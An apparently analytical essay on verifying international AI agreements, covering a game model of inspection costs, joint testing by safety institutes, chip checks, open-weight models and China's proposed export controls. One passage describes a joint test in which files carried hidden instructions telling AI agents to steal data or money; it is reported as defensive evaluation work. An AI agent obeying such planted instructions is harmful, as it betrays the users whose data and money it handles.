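An AI inspection could expose a wary government's military or commercial secrets and embarrass it politically. Coe and Vaynman's model includes only the harm from revealing information that would help an opponent in a conflict, but a ruler who fears protest also has reason to worry about embarrassment.

| Inspection | Violations detected | Cost in secrets | Cost in embarrassment | Total cost |
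|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government declares its own results | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Foreign experts supervise tests | 60% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Foreign experts get full access | 90% | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Suppose a government gains 6 if it breaks the agreement unnoticed and loses 6 if it is caught. It then benefits from cheating whenever the chance of detection is below 50 percent, so declared results aren't enough. A government willing to accept a loss of 5 from inspection can agree to supervised tests, but one willing to accept a loss of only 3 can't agree to anything useful, because the only inspection it would allow detects just 20 percent of violations.

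A greater temptation to cheat makes agreement harder. If an unnoticed violation were worth 18, detection would have to reach 75 percent. Only full access would achieve that, and neither government would accept it.

Now suppose the inspectors promise to keep their results confidential. If this lowers the embarrassment of supervised tests from 2 to 0.5 (the results might still leak), the total burden falls to 2.5, and the government that will accept at most 3 can agree. The inspectors still catch 60 percent of violations, so the other government loses nothing. The UAE accepted checks on G42 on similar terms.

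The public loses a great deal, however. If inspectors found that a popular chatbot gives usable advice on making nerve gas, both governments would know, but the chatbot's users and other countries that allow it would not. Independent researchers couldn't check the finding. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the fault or the inspecting government had overlooked it in exchange for a trade concession. The governments could publish only whether the system passed, much as the missile sensor gave a yes or no, but announcing a failure might by itself cause most of the embarrassment.

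### What rivals could safely work on together

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, rate four kinds of joint work by the risk that the work will make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

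| Joint work | More powerful AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Research on verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

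These ratings are judgements by researchers at Western institutions, and they don't cover the risk of embarrassment. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could avoid revealing sensitive information by testing, for example, how often a model produces false or biased content. That would protect military secrets, but it resembles how American testers counted Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek's answers. China might find a joint test like this harder to accept than one on software bugs.

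### Test methods and incident alerts

Test methods are the easiest to share, because a government can explain how to run a good test without revealing any results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the first guidance document from the international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network has published it, so testers in China and India can use it too.

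Even testing methods can be sensitive, because techniques that help testers find out how dangerous a model could be can also help developers make it more capable. Bucknall and colleagues note, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), therefore recommends "selective disclosure". Evaluators should publish their purpose, methods and uncertainties, but withhold details that could help someone misuse a model or spoil the test.

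Rivals have shared safety technology before. Bucknall and colleagues write that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

Incident alerts are harder to share because a government has to admit that something went wrong. The United States and China have announced a channel for alerts but haven't publicly defined what counts as an incident. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on a common definition, what each alert should contain and who should receive it. The two governments could settle all of this before either has an incident to report.

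### What the institutes learned by testing together

The institutes' network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and the Gulf states are not members. The network has published three joint tests, all before it dropped "safety" from its name in late 2025. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no later tests.

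The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented its November 2024 pilot as a way to learn about testing methods, not to judge the model it tested. A second exercise, in February 2025, compared models across languages. The third, in July 2025, examined agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools. Kenya wrote tasks for this exercise, Singapore's part covered fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain's covered hacking. The United States didn't take part.

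*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the exercise. In the part that Singapore led, testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file with hidden instructions to steal data or money. To pass these, the agent had to ignore the hidden instructions without refusing the innocent request. One agent passed 46 percent of its tasks on average and the other 23 percent. The best scores in the previous exercise, which tested conversation, were about 99 percent. The exercises used different models and tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but agents seem harder to make safe.

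One country would have had difficulty making some of the findings alone. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian institute's Farsi speakers concluded that the agents were worse at following Farsi instructions in general, including malicious ones, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Human graders and AI models grading the same answers disagreed in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the language and the model, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An Indian institute could have helped with Telugu and Hindi.

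The testers also found faults in their own tests. One hacking task told the agents to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A government that received only the final score might have blamed the model for those failures.

The participants revealed few secrets in this exercise and risked little embarrassment. Seah and colleagues label the models A to F instead of naming them, and describe the method as more important than the results. The hacking tests used only two openly released models, so no company had to hand over a secret model for those tests. China could probably join a test like this at little risk, if the members invited it. But the exercise is weak evidence that rivals could test each other's unreleased models. Even close partners may want to withhold some information. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which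 Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should keep some kinds of information from the network and decide on others case by case.

### Checking chips and opening models

Checks on computing hardware are harder to accept because inspectors may have to enter a data centre. They could then estimate whether a country has enough chips to train a model above an agreed size, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that they might also learn which security systems protect the building. Methods for checking how people use the chips are still at an early stage and would have to withstand physical tampering. Spot checks on chip shipments could serve as a backup.

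Bucknall and colleagues rate verification research as less risky than joint evaluations, but designing a seal together is much easier than letting a rival attach it to your computers. A rival that helps design the seal could also build in a way to cheat, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the design and paying people who find flaws in it. A count of China's chips would reveal nothing about censorship, so it might cause the government little embarrassment at home. But it could show Washington how well American export limits are working, including whether any chips had got around them.

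Access to an unreleased model is probably the hardest thing to share. A tester might only send the model questions, or might examine its internal workings and retrain it. Deeper access gives more reliable results but makes theft easier. Even the model's answers can be valuable, as the dispute over distillation showed, so Washington is unlikely to let Chinese testers ask unlimited questions.

The Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed observation flights over other members' territory, suggests a way to limit what AI testers see. Members agree in advance on a limit to the resolution of the aircraft's sensors, and the observed country can inspect the aircraft or supply its own. For an AI test, foreign experts could bring an agreed set of questions, watch the host run them on its own computers and take home only the scores. They would still need proof that the host had tested the model it uses,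 not a safer version.

### Models that anyone can download

Chinese companies that publish their models' weights already give outsiders much of this access. Testers don't need the Chinese government's consent to use it, as the American tests of DeepSeek showed. They can keep their questions private, repeat a test on the same version of the model, and retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed.

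This resembles the satellite surveillance that helped the United States and the Soviet Union limit their missiles. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms talks in 1964 failed and similar ones later succeeded because satellites had improved. Each side could check the other from above, so neither had to admit inspectors.

Testing a downloaded model can still leave a lot hidden. The weights don't come with a list of the training data or a record of what went wrong during training. The company may also have a stronger unreleased model or know about unreported accidents. Nor can testing the model show how the state uses it, such as whether police use it for routine translation or to identify protesters from their messages.

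In the example, suppose outsiders who test downloaded models catch 40 percent of violations, while declared results reveal 20 percent. If the two methods miss violations independently, both will miss the same 48 percent (0.6 × 0.8), so together they catch 52 percent. The government that will accept a cost of no more than 3 can now make a useful agreement by declaring its results, at a cost of 1. This works only for rules about released models, such as a ban on helping people make weapons. Outsiders' tests would add almost nothing for a rule about secret training or police use.

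### Do China's new export controls close this route?

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the export control list, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The government described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that 23 of the technologies concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. The main targets are top-ranked models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

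The draft would cover running a restricted model on servers abroad, but not using it through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send the model questions). The list was still a draft in late October, but companies have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). On 22 October a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

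Foreigners can still download and test Chinese models, and Beijing can't recall the copies they already have. But the controls would give Beijing more say over future releases, and it could let weaker models out while keeping the strongest at home. Beijing may only want to keep valuable technology from rivals, but outside testers would still lose access to the models it kept at home.

They could still question a restricted model online, but they couldn't retrain it or be sure it hadn't changed between tests. The company could also read their questions and close their accounts. If these limits reduced the share of violations they caught from 40 to 25 percent, their tests and the declared results together would catch only 40 percent (1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4). That is below the 50 percent needed, so the government that will bear a cost of only 3 would again have no useful agreement it could accept.
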